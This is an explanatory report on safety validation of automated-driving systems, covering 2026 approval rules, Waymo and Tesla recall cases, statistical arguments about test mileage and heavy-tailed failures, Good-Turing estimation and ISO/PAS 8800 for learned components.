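An overlooked scenario contributes nothing to the sum, however dangerous it is. The safety factor leaves some room for such omissions. If the company requires the system to be twice as safe as human drivers, overlooked scenarios can add as much risk as all the catalogued ones combined before the balance turns negative. But the catalogue doesn't show whether a factor of two is enough.

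After release, the framework relies on a team that watches the customer fleet around the clock for unusual clusters of *minimal risk manoeuvres*, in which the car stops safely because it can't continue and the driver hasn't taken over. The team can then switch the system off on the affected stretch of road. Monitoring would help with a place where many cars stop for no obvious reason, but it is less likely to reveal an obstacle that the sensors don't detect, because the car has no reason to stop before hitting it. Werling and colleagues report that the Personal Pilot L3 is performing as expected in customer use, but they publish no figures.

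Data from the fleet is also unlikely to confirm the total. Showing with 95% confidence that severe and fatal injuries occur less than 150 times per billion hours would require 20 million hours of use without such an injury. If 10,000 cars each used the system for 100 hours a year (invented figures), this would take 20 years. BMW has also stopped selling new cars with the system.

### What approval requires in 2026

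Werling and colleagues write that a Level 3 system must meet the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, which requires monitoring after release. German rules also require a comparison with human drivers. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) quotes a demand for test cases that can show the automated vehicle is safer than human-driven ones. It also cites paragraphs that call for operation free of hazards, and no vehicle could comply with these if an authority took them literally.

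The UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted a broader regulation on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Countries have six months to object before a new UN regulation takes effect, so approvals in 2026 still depend on the older rules. Under the new regulation, manufacturers must use a *safety case*, a structured argument backed by evidence, to demonstrate that their system poses no unreasonable risk. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) notes that international rules already required such an argument for approval.

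The forum also considered a parallel global technical regulation, which calls for tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft doesn't prescribe a single performance figure. Japan's representative explained that both drafts rely more on the company's safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

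For known scenarios, this amounts to a coverage target that the manufacturer largely sets itself and must justify to the authority. For unknown scenarios, the manufacturer doesn't seem to have to prove a fixed rate before approval, and much depends on what it reports afterwards. A calculation like BMW's could be part of the safety case, but the authority would have to examine its assumptions, especially that the sensors are independent, because the total could be below the human rate even if those assumptions were wrong.

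In the United States, federal guidance on automated driving is voluntary. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports that the road safety agency NHTSA is updating the guidance, may add a chapter on safety cases, and is accepting comments until July 2027.

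## Triggering events that Waymo and Tesla vehicles met on public roads

The federal guidance is voluntary, so no U.S. federal agency examines an automated car's hazard analysis before the car goes into service, although California and some other states require a permit. Once a company finds a safety defect, federal law requires it to recall the cars and send NHTSA a report on the defect and the remedy. NHTSA publishes these reports, so outsiders can check which conditions the cars failed in, but not which triggering events the company had listed or tested beforehand.

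Most of the useful reports come from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. Waymo owns the whole fleet, so its recalls consist of software updates and new limits on where the cars may drive. The reports are short, and in two of the most important ones, on floods and construction zones, Waymo left the field for the cause empty. The description of the defect gives part of the cause.

### A flood the car had detected

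On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* gives the location as San Antonio, Texas. Waymo writes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water it might not be able to drive through, slowed down and kept going. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles.

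The perception system detected the water well enough to raise the alarm, but the driving decision was wrong. That decision is hard because a camera or laser scanner can detect the water's surface without measuring its depth. Suppose, for illustration, that only 1 in 50 of the wet patches the software flags is too deep to cross. A car that stopped for all of them would make 49 needless stops on fast roads for every necessary one, risking a rear-end collision each time. Slowing down is sensible for a puddle, but the car can still lose control in deep water.

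An engineer with "flooded lane" on a list of triggering events could easily have passed this car if the test checked only whether the system detected the water, which it did. The entry is useful only with a requirement for what the car should do after detecting water, including when the depth is unknown.

Waymo responded on the same day by shrinking the operational design domain. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep the cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. This restriction didn't correct the faulty decision, and Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report on 6 May. The restriction also requires someone to predict where water will collect. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were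 entering flooded streets. The restriction therefore hadn't solved the flooding problem, though these may have been slower streets that it didn't cover.

### Thirteen incidents on three days

The next recall concerns freeway construction zones and covers the 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a driver. Waymo lists 13 incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

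| Date in 2026 | Area | Incidents | What the cars did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April | Phoenix | 1 | Drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned construction zone |
| 19 April | Phoenix | 5 | The same |
| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | Drove between cones into lanes with active construction |

Waymo says the system failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The first is a failure of perception and the second is a failure of the driving decision. For Phoenix, Waymo says the cars didn't recognise the signs. For the Bay Area, it leaves both causes open. A car might have missed the cones, or it might have detected them and driven between them because something in its own lane seemed more dangerous. Waymo doesn't name the other hazards.

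These two failures need different tests. Pictures of cones in different light and weather would help with the first but not the second, which appears only when the vehicle must weigh the closed lane against another danger.

The conditions were obvious to at least one passenger. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports the account of Elliot Slade, whose taxi drove through a construction zone in May. He described signs, flashing lights and police in the distance, and said the car sped up. The Phoenix closures were even easier to anticipate. The road authorities had planned them, so Waymo could in principle have known about them before the cars set off. Its remedy includes a better way of identifying planned closures.

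The stopping rule in the 2019 ISO specification assumes that failures happen independently, but 13 independent incidents would be unlikely to fall on only three days. Many cars run the same software, so when one misreads a closure, the next one along will probably misread it too. The 95% interval around a count of 13 would run from about 7 to 22 if the incidents were independent, but from about 3 to 38 if they amount to three occasions with about four cars each. A team that treats every car as separate evidence will therefore be far too sure of the rate it has measured.

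Waymo restricted freeway driving after the April incidents until it had introduced operational changes. It restricted freeway driving again after the May incidents. It began installing new software on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every car capable of driverless operation by 29 June. The update improves the recognition of construction zones, gives them higher priority and makes the car slow down when it detects that it may already be in one. Slowing down is meant to limit the harm when the car recognises a zone too late, much as ISO's braking limit is meant to limit the harm from false activations.

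Three incidents occurred in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, or about one every 13 days. To show with 95% confidence that the update had cut this rate to a tenth, Waymo would have needed about 380 days of similar freeway driving without an incident. This estimate is rough, partly because freeways were off limits for some of the 38 days. But Waymo returned to freeways nine days after the first installation, so it must have relied on other evidence, presumably from simulation, test tracks or drives with a person at the wheel. The recall report doesn't describe any such evidence.

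### Closed lanes again in November

On 5 November, three Waymo taxis entered an active construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were creating a *traffic break*, a rolling roadblock in which police hold back the traffic behind them. The dates come from a spokesman for California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), quoted in The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*.

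The California DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard". According to CBS News, the department noted that the new incidents happened after Waymo had taken corrective action over the May incidents. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other cities, but said it would continue testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) counts this as the company's second freeway pause. Waymo's report records restrictions in April and in May, so November's was at least the third.

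On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, one of them for closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) draws on the filing and lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo says that none caused a collision or an injury. The recall covers 4,488 fifth- and sixth-generation vehicles. The Machine Record, an incident register, cites a press report that gives a figure of 3,871 for the November recalls. This figure was probably copied from the June filing, which has the same number.

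The cars again entered a closed part of a freeway and kept driving, the same hazardous behaviour as in June. Every driverless Waymo had received the June update more than three months before the first of the new incidents, so that update didn't eliminate the behaviour. It is less clear whether the same weakness caused it, because Waymo told reporters only that cars may enter a closed lane in "unusual circumstances", according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The software might still fail to recognise some arrangements of cones, or it might recognise the closure and enter for a reason that the June update didn't address. The new defect is also broader, since it concerns closed lanes in general and affects the sixth-generation cars, which the June recall left out.

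On ISO's map, Waymo had moved some scenarios from Area 2, the known unsafe ones, to Area 1, and then found similar scenarios that were still unsafe. The traffic break resembles the earlier scenarios only loosely, because the police close the road with moving cars rather than with cones or a sign at a fixed place. A test programme built around construction layouts would probably not include it. In Zhu's classification, a traffic break is a behaviour, while a row of cones is the presence of an object.

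Waymo had a similar problem with school buses. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, Waymo describes a car that slowed to 5 mph for such a bus on 22 September 2025, then drove on before the arm had folded back. The car evidently reacted to the bus, so the fault seems to lie in its decision to proceed. The recall covers software released on or after 20 August 2025 and before 5 November, which suggests that an update introduced the problem.

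That remedy seems not to have worked either. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it had failed. The Straits Times reports that most of the violations under review took place after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy.

### A police officer hidden by passing traffic

The second November recall stems from a collision on 8 May 2026 at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. The car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but passing vehicles then blocked its view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle coming out from behind a large obstruction. This account comes from *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* on AutoSpies, a car-enthusiast site, but the Reuters report in The Straits Times agrees on the main point, that the officer was temporarily out of sight. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo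 per 4.488 robotaxi* also says the car obeyed the signal and stopped at the line.

The system detected the officer and interpreted the signal correctly, but apparently stopped applying the instruction once the officer was out of view. The tracker in the MoSAFE example similarly has to keep a vehicle in memory for a few missed frames. An instruction has to be retained for longer, but it is not obvious how long. A car that keeps waiting for permission after the officer has left will block the junction.

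"Police officer directing traffic" is an easy entry to think of, and this car would have passed a simple test of it. The collision required the officer, something passing in front of the officer, and another vehicle hidden from view. The officer and the obstruction may be enough to cause the wrong decision, which then leads to a crash because of the hidden vehicle. This is the problem of pairs and triples from the list-building methods. A test engineer could find this combination by adding an occlusion to every test in which the car has to retain earlier information.

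Waymo started installing the update in mid-September and finished on 6 November, before it filed the recall. The filing date is therefore weak evidence of when the company learned of the problem, and the number of recalls per year would be a poor measure of how quickly a fleet's operator discovers new triggering events.

### A pickup truck towed backwards

The collisions of December 2023 are a better example of a triggering event that few lists would have included. In Phoenix, a tow truck was pulling a backward-facing pickup truck at an angle, partly across a turning lane and partly across a traffic lane. A Waymo car struck the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car struck the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled the software in 444 vehicles in February 2024.

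Waymo explained that the cars wrongly predicted how the pickup would move because it pointed in a different direction from the truck towing it. Vehicles nearly always travel roughly where they point, or straight backwards. Software that has learned this from ordinary traffic could expect a pickup at such an angle to leave the lane, and plan a path through the space the pickup was about to occupy. Because the cars had detected the pickup but mispredicted its motion, and prediction connects perception and decision, the error doesn't fit well into either category.

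An analyst using HAZOP might have thought of a tow truck by applying the guide word "reverse" to a vehicle's orientation, but would still have had to add the angle and the persistent mismatch between heading and movement. Zhu's matrix has a column for interactions between road users, where "towed vehicle" would fit, but an analyst who entered it there would not necessarily think of a badly towed one. A search in simulation could find the failure only if the simulator lets a vehicle move in a direction other than the one it faces. A designer who models cars in the usual way would have excluded such movement without noticing.

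The second collision shows that the failure was repeatable, at least for this pickup and this version of the software. Because the fleet ran identical software, the two collisions were in effect the same test run twice, a few minutes apart, with the same result.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Low sun is a hazard that drivers know well, and ISO named it in the 2019 specification. In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that needs human supervision, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one of them, the car killed a pedestrian. The investigation initially covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

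In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an *engineering analysis*, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall request, and extended it to about 3.2 million vehicles. This stage does not mean that NHTSA has found a defect in the cars.

NHTSA is examining whether the cameras can see through glare, and whether the system detects when they can't and warns the driver in time. In crashes that the agency reviewed, the system either had not detected the poor visibility or had alerted the driver only just before impact. Failing to see through glare and failing to detect poor visibility are both failures of perception, but the second concerns the system's own condition. BMW's traffic-jam system relies on the same ability when it must recognise rain and hand over to the driver.

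Tesla relies on cameras, so it has no lidar or radar data to override a wrong camera reading. A second kind of sensor would probably help most with glare, which blinds a camera without affecting radar. Dense fog or dust can degrade lidar too, so the benefit in those conditions depends on which sensor is added.

To calculate a failure rate from the four crashes, NHTSA would need to know how many miles the system had covered in poor visibility and how often a driver had taken over before anything happened. The system probably failed to respond to poor visibility more often than the crash count suggests, because an alert driver who brakes in time prevents a crash.

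### From a category to a test

| Case | How easy the condition was to name | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Flooded road, April 2026 | Easy | Decision |
| Closed ramps in Phoenix, April 2026 | Easy: ISO names construction sites | Perception |
| Cones in the Bay Area, May 2026 | Easy: ISO names construction sites | Perception, decision or both |
| Closed lanes, October and November 2026 | Easy in general, harder for a traffic break | Not public |
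| School bus, September 2025 | Easy | Probably decision |
| Officer out of sight, May 2026 | Easy for the officer, harder with the occlusion | Keeping to an instruction |
| Towed pickup, December 2023 | Hard | Prediction |
| Glare, fog and dust, Tesla | Easy: ISO names low sun | Perception, according to NHTSA's account so far |

Most of these conditions belong to categories that any experienced engineer could name, and the events do not show that Waymo or Tesla had left them off their lists. A company can list construction zones, test hundreds of them and still release a car that drives into one, because the category covers a great many different sites.

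Even a few conditions at a lane closure produce many combinations. The lane can close on the left, on the right or at a ramp, and workers can mark it with cones, barrels or signs alone. It can be day or night, traffic ahead can be moving, slow or stopped, and there may or may not be another hazard in the open lane. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 108 combinations, without varying details such as the spacing of the cones. If the car fails only at night with slow traffic ahead and another hazard in the open lane, it passes 99 of the 108 tests. A team that tested 20 combinations at random would have about a 15% chance of missing all nine failures.

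That 15% is not bad, and it suggests that a coverage target can work for a category like this if the team divides it finely enough. But the division has to include the feature that matters. For the Bay Area cars, that feature may have been the competing hazard, and an engineer who thinks of construction zones as a perception problem would have no reason to vary it.

Simulation searches should suit failures of decision, because the software can receive the positions of cones and water as numbers. But Koren and colleagues rewarded their algorithm for collisions, and none of the eleven closed-lane incidents in the autumn ended in one. An algorithm rewarded only for crashes could have produced the same manoeuvre thousands of times without recording a failure. Someone must first think of closed lanes and add "enters a closed lane" to the definition of failure.

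Many of these conditions were discovered while the cars were carrying passengers. Waymo says it discovered the September 2025 school-bus event through field monitoring. This is only partly inductive analysis in the 2019 sense. Operating the fleet does serve as a search for unknown triggers, but it exposes the public to the risk during the search, and the company still has to show statistically that the remaining triggers are rare.

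### A low crash rate and an unsafe lane

Waymo's average record is good. By September 2025, its cars had driven 127 million miles (about 204 million km) without a driver, and the company reported around 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Rivers mentions Waymo's more recent claim of 95% fewer serious crashes. These are the company's own comparisons, but a Los Angeles Times analysis of federal data also found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. Waymo's accidents in Los Angeles tripled last year because it had many more cars there.

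Cars with such a record can still repeatedly drive into construction zones. The simplest reason is that the eleven incidents in October and November added no crashes to the record. A crash rate measures harm, whereas the DMV was concerned about the hazard. If a car drives through a closed lane while the workers are elsewhere, the drive adds a few crash-free miles and the rate improves slightly.

The early 127 million miles were also driven almost entirely on ordinary streets, because Waymo did not open its freeway service to the public until November 2025. The human figures Waymo used for comparison were for such streets too. These miles therefore provide hardly any evidence about freeway construction zones. Adding freeway miles could lower the crash rate even if the software did not improve, since freeways generally have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. A fair comparison would have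 to treat freeways and city streets separately, just as BMW compares its system with human driving in traffic jams.

Even if some of the entries into closed lanes did end in serious injuries, the fleet's average safety record could still look excellent. As an invented example, suppose human drivers would cause 20 serious crashes over some distance and the fleet causes one, which is 95% fewer. Over the same distance, the fleet also enters closed lanes 50 times, and each entry has a 2% chance of seriously injuring a worker. This adds one expected injury, so the fleet's advantage falls from 95% to 90%. But if all 50 entries happened at one long-running construction site, the crew there would face a 64% chance of at least one serious injury.

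ISO's rule against a systematically unacceptable scenario is meant for cases like this, and the DMV's order follows a similar logic. The order bans Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, where they repeatedly failed in the same way, but lets them continue on city streets. To return to freeways, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, according to CBS News. The department has not announced a required mileage or a permitted incident rate, so the condition resembles a coverage target, and someone will have to decide how many kinds of construction zone the evidence must cover.

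## What stays unseen when the component is learned

The evidence the DMV has asked for would be easier to judge if a car that handled one construction zone always handled similar ones. Engineers can often assume this kind of consistency with written rules. In ISO's skateboard example, a plausibility check discards any pedestrian who moves too fast. An engineer can look up the limit in the code, then test one person just below it and one just above it. The engineer needn't repeat the tests with a different coat, because the rule doesn't use colour.

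A neural network contains no such limit to look up. Training adjusts a large set of numbers until the network's outputs match the labels, and those outputs can depend on anything in the training pictures that helped produce the match, including the colour of a coat.

### Pedestrians in yellow

*Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, by the self-driving car safety engineer Philip Koopman, describes an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Koopman's team found the problem and thinks the developers had not trained the system in rain or in construction zones, where people often wear yellow.

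The system might detect someone in a grey coat in heavy rain and miss a road worker in yellow on a dry day. The entry "pedestrian in rain" doesn't describe this weakness. If a test team happened to use a yellow dummy in the rain, the car would fail and the engineers might blame the rain.

Suppose one in 50 people who walk in the rain wears bright yellow, and the detector misses all of them. A test with one randomly chosen pedestrian has a 98% chance of passing. With 50 randomly chosen pedestrians, there is a 36% chance that none of them wears yellow. The team needs about 150 for a 95% chance of including at least one. Repeating the test 150 times with the same grey dummy wouldn't help. Checking off "pedestrian in rain" therefore requires the same statistical reasoning as a long test drive, on a smaller scale.

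Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, shows other misses that don't fit the usual categories. One detector missed a person next to a light pole, and another miss occurred in front of a dark vehicle. These single examples don't show how common such misses are.

He also shows results from an experiment that Szegedy and colleagues published in 2013. They took a picture of a bus that a network had classified correctly and changed it so slightly that they had to magnify the difference to make it visible. The network no longer classified the picture as a bus. Unlike the effects of rain, the change was calculated to mislead the network, but the experiment shows that two pictures can look the same to a person and still be classified differently. Blur and haze do occur on the road, and both were also a significant problem in tests on a neural network at Carnegie Mellon's robotics centre.

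A combination of ordinary things can also change what the car should do. If a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, the car should stop, wait for the person to cross and then go. But if a construction worker holds a stop sign on a loose pole, the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign around. A list could contain "pedestrian", "pole" and "stop sign", and the car could pass many tests for each, without anyone having tested whether it can tell these two situations apart.

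### Old mileage and new software

If the developers retrain the network on pictures of people in yellow, it may get better at detecting them but worse at detecting, say, cyclists at night. For this reason, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts test driving as evidence of reliability only for the software version that did the driving. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, makes the same objection to mileage calculations like RAND's, and adds that changes on the road can make earlier experience irrelevant. If a company updated its software every week and had to repeat RAND's 275 million miles each time, a fleet of 4,000 cars would have to average more than 650 km/h around the clock.

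A reply in the same *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* discussion agrees that the assumption of unchanged conditions is normally wrong, but defends the calculation as a check. If a company has driven too few miles to support its claim even when all of them count, the claim is certainly too optimistic.

Discarding all the mileage from before a change seems wasteful, especially when the change is small. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) use *conservative Bayesian inference* to calculate how much of that mileage a company can still count as evidence. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior distribution, which hardly anyone can justify for a new car. In the conservative version, the assessor specifies only a few constraints on the prior, and the calculation uses the least favourable distribution that satisfies them.

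In their example, the company is 90% confident before road testing that its car is 100 times safer than human drivers. It wants to be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as they are. The least favourable distribution puts the remaining 10% on a death rate just above the human one, because a much more dangerous car would probably reveal itself sooner. The odds that the car is good enough start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1:

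miles without a death = ln(19 / 9) / (human death rate − death rate of the safer car)

This gives 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. If the company starts only 10% confident, it needs 476 million miles, well above RAND's. Most of the reduction therefore comes from the prior belief, which the company has to support with other evidence, such as verifying a simple backup system that doesn't use machine learning.

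After 69 million miles without a death, the company updates the software. How much further it has to drive depends on how confident it is that the new version is at least as safe as the old one.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 90% | 117 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

(The 90% row comes from applying their formula.) Below about 95%, the new version needs more miles than the old one needed from scratch. This is because the assessor initially gave the old version a 90% chance of being 100 times safer than human drivers, but has judged the new one only by comparison with the old.

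At 80% confidence, the formula requires at least about 160 million new miles, however far the old version has driven. The old version's record can't rule out the least favourable case, in which that version was nearly perfect and the update made the car worse.

A company would need good reasons to claim 99% confidence. A history of 100 updates, at most one of which made the car more dangerous, might be enough if anyone could measure this for each update. Waymo's school-bus problem, which apparently arrived with an update, suggests that such confidence is hard to justify.

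In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) apply the method to a car that moves from winter to summer driving with the same software. They assume that difficult scenarios make up 14% of driving in winter and 9% in summer, and take this as grounds for 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter. In this example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure provide as much evidence about summer safety as about 120 failure-free summer scenarios.

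They leave software updates to future work. The comparison would be harder for updates, because weather records can show that summer is easier, but no outside record compares two sets of network weights. The company could compare the two versions in simulation or on old recordings, but its confidence would depend on how realistic those tests are.

It could also extrapolate from a falling failure rate. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* allows such a trend as support but still requires some road testing of every version, because reliability can drop from one version to the next. Another option is to release the new version to a few cars first and expand as they drive safely, which keeps the number of people at risk low while there is little evidence. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*,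 describe earlier work on this approach, which uses safe driving so far to predict safety only for a limited period ahead.

### Ten thousand rare events

Updates are supposed to make the car safer, and each failure gives developers something to correct. The benefit of each correction depends on how many kinds of failure there are. If 10,000 kinds of event each make the car fail once in 10 billion km, together they cause a failure every million km, and correcting one of them removes a ten-thousandth of the failures.

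Suppose a car can fail in 10,000 equally likely ways and fails once every million km on average. By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 204 million km without a driver. Over that distance, the hypothetical car would fail about 200 times, nearly always for a different reason. If the developers corrected every one of these faults, the average distance between failures would rise to 1.02 million km. They would have to drive almost 7 billion km to see half of the 10,000 kinds of failure.

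Koopman made this argument in 2018 by comparing two cars that each fail once per million miles over a billion miles of testing.

| | First car | Second car |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of failure | 100 | 100,000 |
| Each kind occurs once in | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Kinds seen during the test | All, about 10 times each | About 1% |
| Failure rate after correcting them | Close to zero, with luck | One per 1.01 million miles |

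The second car's failures have a *heavy tail*, meaning many rare kinds that together are too common to ignore. Real cars probably have a mixture of common and rare failures. Suppose half of all failures come from 50 kinds that each occur once in 100 million km, and the other half from 5,000 kinds that each occur once in 10 billion km. A billion km of testing and correcting increases the distance between failures from 1 million to 2.2 million km, mostly by removing the common kinds. The next billion increases it only to 2.4 million, so extrapolating from the first billion would greatly overestimate the improvement.

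Nobody knows how heavy the tail is for real driving, and Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on one of his slides. His argument is about the number of different causes and works even if every crash is equally severe. A commenter on the forum post *What's hard about long tails* objects that tails have to end somewhere, since an insurer can't lose more than the value of everything it insures, but this limits only the size of a single loss.

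### When one fix helps with several events

A more serious objection is that the argument treats every kind of failure as separate. If training on yellow raincoats also helps with yellow umbrellas and yellow road signs, one correction removes several kinds of failure at once.

Suppose the 10,000 kinds of failure form 100 families of 100, and correcting one member corrects the whole family. Each family then causes a failure once in 100 million km. After 100 million km of testing, the developers have seen 63% of the families, and correcting them increases the distance between failures from 1 million to 2.7 million km. If each correction repairs only half of its family, the distance rises to about 1.5 million km. If each correction repairs only the kind of failure that was seen, it rises to 1.01 million km. The disagreement is therefore largely about how far a correction generalises. Developers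 could measure this by correcting one kind of failure and testing related kinds they had kept out of the training data.

*The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development* takes the optimistic view that the software team corrects every mistake a car makes and that these corrections make the system safer. This view assumes that the corrections work. It also doesn't settle how much driving is needed, because even the second car in Koopman's comparison gets safer with each correction.

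Waymo's school-bus recall is a discouraging example, since the school district in Austin, Texas, said violations continued after the December 2025 update (Education Week, 2026). NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) covers one case, on 12 January 2026. Koopman cites a *Wired* report that the district had tried to help train the cars, without success. He suspects that failures are harder to correct in end-to-end models, but calls this speculation. The violations don't by themselves show that retraining failed, since a remote assistant who misjudges the scene can cause the same mistake.

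Failures also seem to repeat more often than they would with a very heavy tail. Waymo's cars entered closed lanes and flooded roads several times, whereas the second car in Koopman's comparison would almost never fail twice for the same reason. But these examples come from recalls, and a company is more likely to recall its software after a repeated failure than after a strange failure that happened once. A complete log of failures would be much better evidence.

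### Good–Turing estimation

With such a log, a team can estimate how much it hasn't seen yet. Suppose the log contains 200 encounters, and 30 of them are of a kind that appears only once. The *Good–Turing estimate*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, is:

chance that the next encounter is of a new kind = kinds seen exactly once / number of encounters = 30 / 200 = 15%

An encounter drawn at random from the log has a 15% chance of being one of the 30 that are the only ones of their kind. Such an encounter would have been new to a team that had seen only the other 199, so the next real encounter should be new about as often.

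The estimate can be inaccurate in a log this short. If ten other kinds appear exactly twice, a common approximation gives a 95% margin of error of about ±7 percentage points. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) analyses this error mathematically.

A team can convert the percentage into a distance between failures. If the 200 encounters are failures and occurred over 1 million km, the car fails once per 5,000 km and fails in a new way about once per 33,000 km. The car would still fail at roughly the second rate if the developers perfectly corrected every known kind of failure and caused no new ones, so the team could compare that rate with a statistical target.

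The estimate could also help settle the dispute about the heavy tail. After 100 million miles, both of Koopman's cars would have failed about 100 times. About 37 of the first car's failures would be of a kind seen only once, compared with practically all of the second car's. The team could see this difference in the logs after a tenth of the test, even though the failure rates are the same.

The method requires independent encounters. If five cars encounter the same closed ramp in one afternoon, the log has five entries for one event. Suppose ten of the 30 unique encounters had each happened to a second car. There would be 210 encounters and only 20 kinds seen once, so the estimate would fall to 9.5% although the team had learned nothing new about the roads. Counting each site once per day would reduce this problem.

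The team also has to agree on what counts as a kind. If every combination of clothing, light and road layout is a separate kind, every encounter is new and the estimate is 100%. If "pedestrian" is a single kind, the estimate may be close to zero, and pedestrians in yellow raincoats are counted as part of a kind the team believes it knows.

Retraining makes this choice harder. A log of failures describes only one version of the software, so the count has to restart after an update. A log of road situations, such as a pickup being towed backwards, stays valid whatever the software does. But people have to define those situations, and the network's errors may not fit their definitions.

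Good–Turing estimation doesn't seem to be an established method in driving safety. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies it to learned systems in general, with examples from sensors that process data on the device. The paper extends the estimate to kinds with too few examples, because one picture of a kind is rarely enough to train on. In the invented log, ten kinds were seen twice, so an estimated further 2 × 10 / 200 = 10% of encounters will be of a kind seen exactly once so far. About a quarter of future encounters would then be of a kind with at most one example.

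### ISO/PAS 8800

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, a specification for learned components in cars. It builds on ISO 26262 and the SOTIF standard, and covers unwanted vehicle behaviour caused by *output insufficiencies*, ISO's term for inadequate outputs of the AI system.

ISO applies safety analysis to the data as well as to the AI system, and gives each about six pages. Part of the system analysis is based on test results. In a traditional project, engineers analyse a design on paper and then test whether they were right. With a neural network, they often need the test results first, because they can't tell from the design what the network will get wrong.

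Zeller's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning* describes this difficulty at Siemens. The case study is a small rover that uses a neural network to detect pedestrians and ultrasonic sensors to measure distances. Zeller extends fault trees so that a branch can end in a "deficiency", which combines a functional insufficiency with the condition that triggers it. Engineers can then see which deficiencies and hardware failures would together cause a collision. But they couldn't yet calculate how likely the collision was, because no method existed for assigning a probability to a deficiency.

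*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) shows why engineers also have to analyse components that ISO 26262 treats as uncritical. Its example, from the chip company Qualcomm, is a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. A learned perception component helps decide whether the road is suitable. If it wrongly accepts a road, drivers may let go of the wheel when they need to steer.

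Because the driver remains responsible, the team assigned no safety integrity level under ISO 26262. In the SOTIF analysis of the same error, they found that it could cause severe injuries that drivers couldn't always prevent, so they had to assess the remaining risk. They traced the hazard to a possible weakness in what the component had learned, and required a different kind of sensing to confirm that the car was on a suitable road.

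A requirement like this has to come from an analysis of the whole vehicle. Werling and colleagues criticise ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already divided the vehicle's permitted risk into error rates for the AI component. They say existing standards don't provide this division for Level 3 systems. MoSAFE's limit on the number of missed frames is the kind of figure that a detector's developers need. Without such a figure, they can follow every step for data and testing and still not know how good the detector has to be.

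ISO also includes post-release measures, such as collecting field data, regularly reviewing the safety argument, and repeating validation and approval after retraining.

### Detecting the unfamiliar while driving

In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman concludes that if developers can't find all the surprises beforehand, the car needs a way to detect them during operation. It can then slow down, stop or ask a person for help.

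A monitor can look for inputs that differ from the training data, called *out-of-distribution* inputs. A flooded road may be easy to recognise as unfamiliar if all the training pictures show dry or wet roads. A damp road is harder to recognise because it lies between two familiar conditions. The worker with the stop sign is harder still because every part of the scene is familiar.

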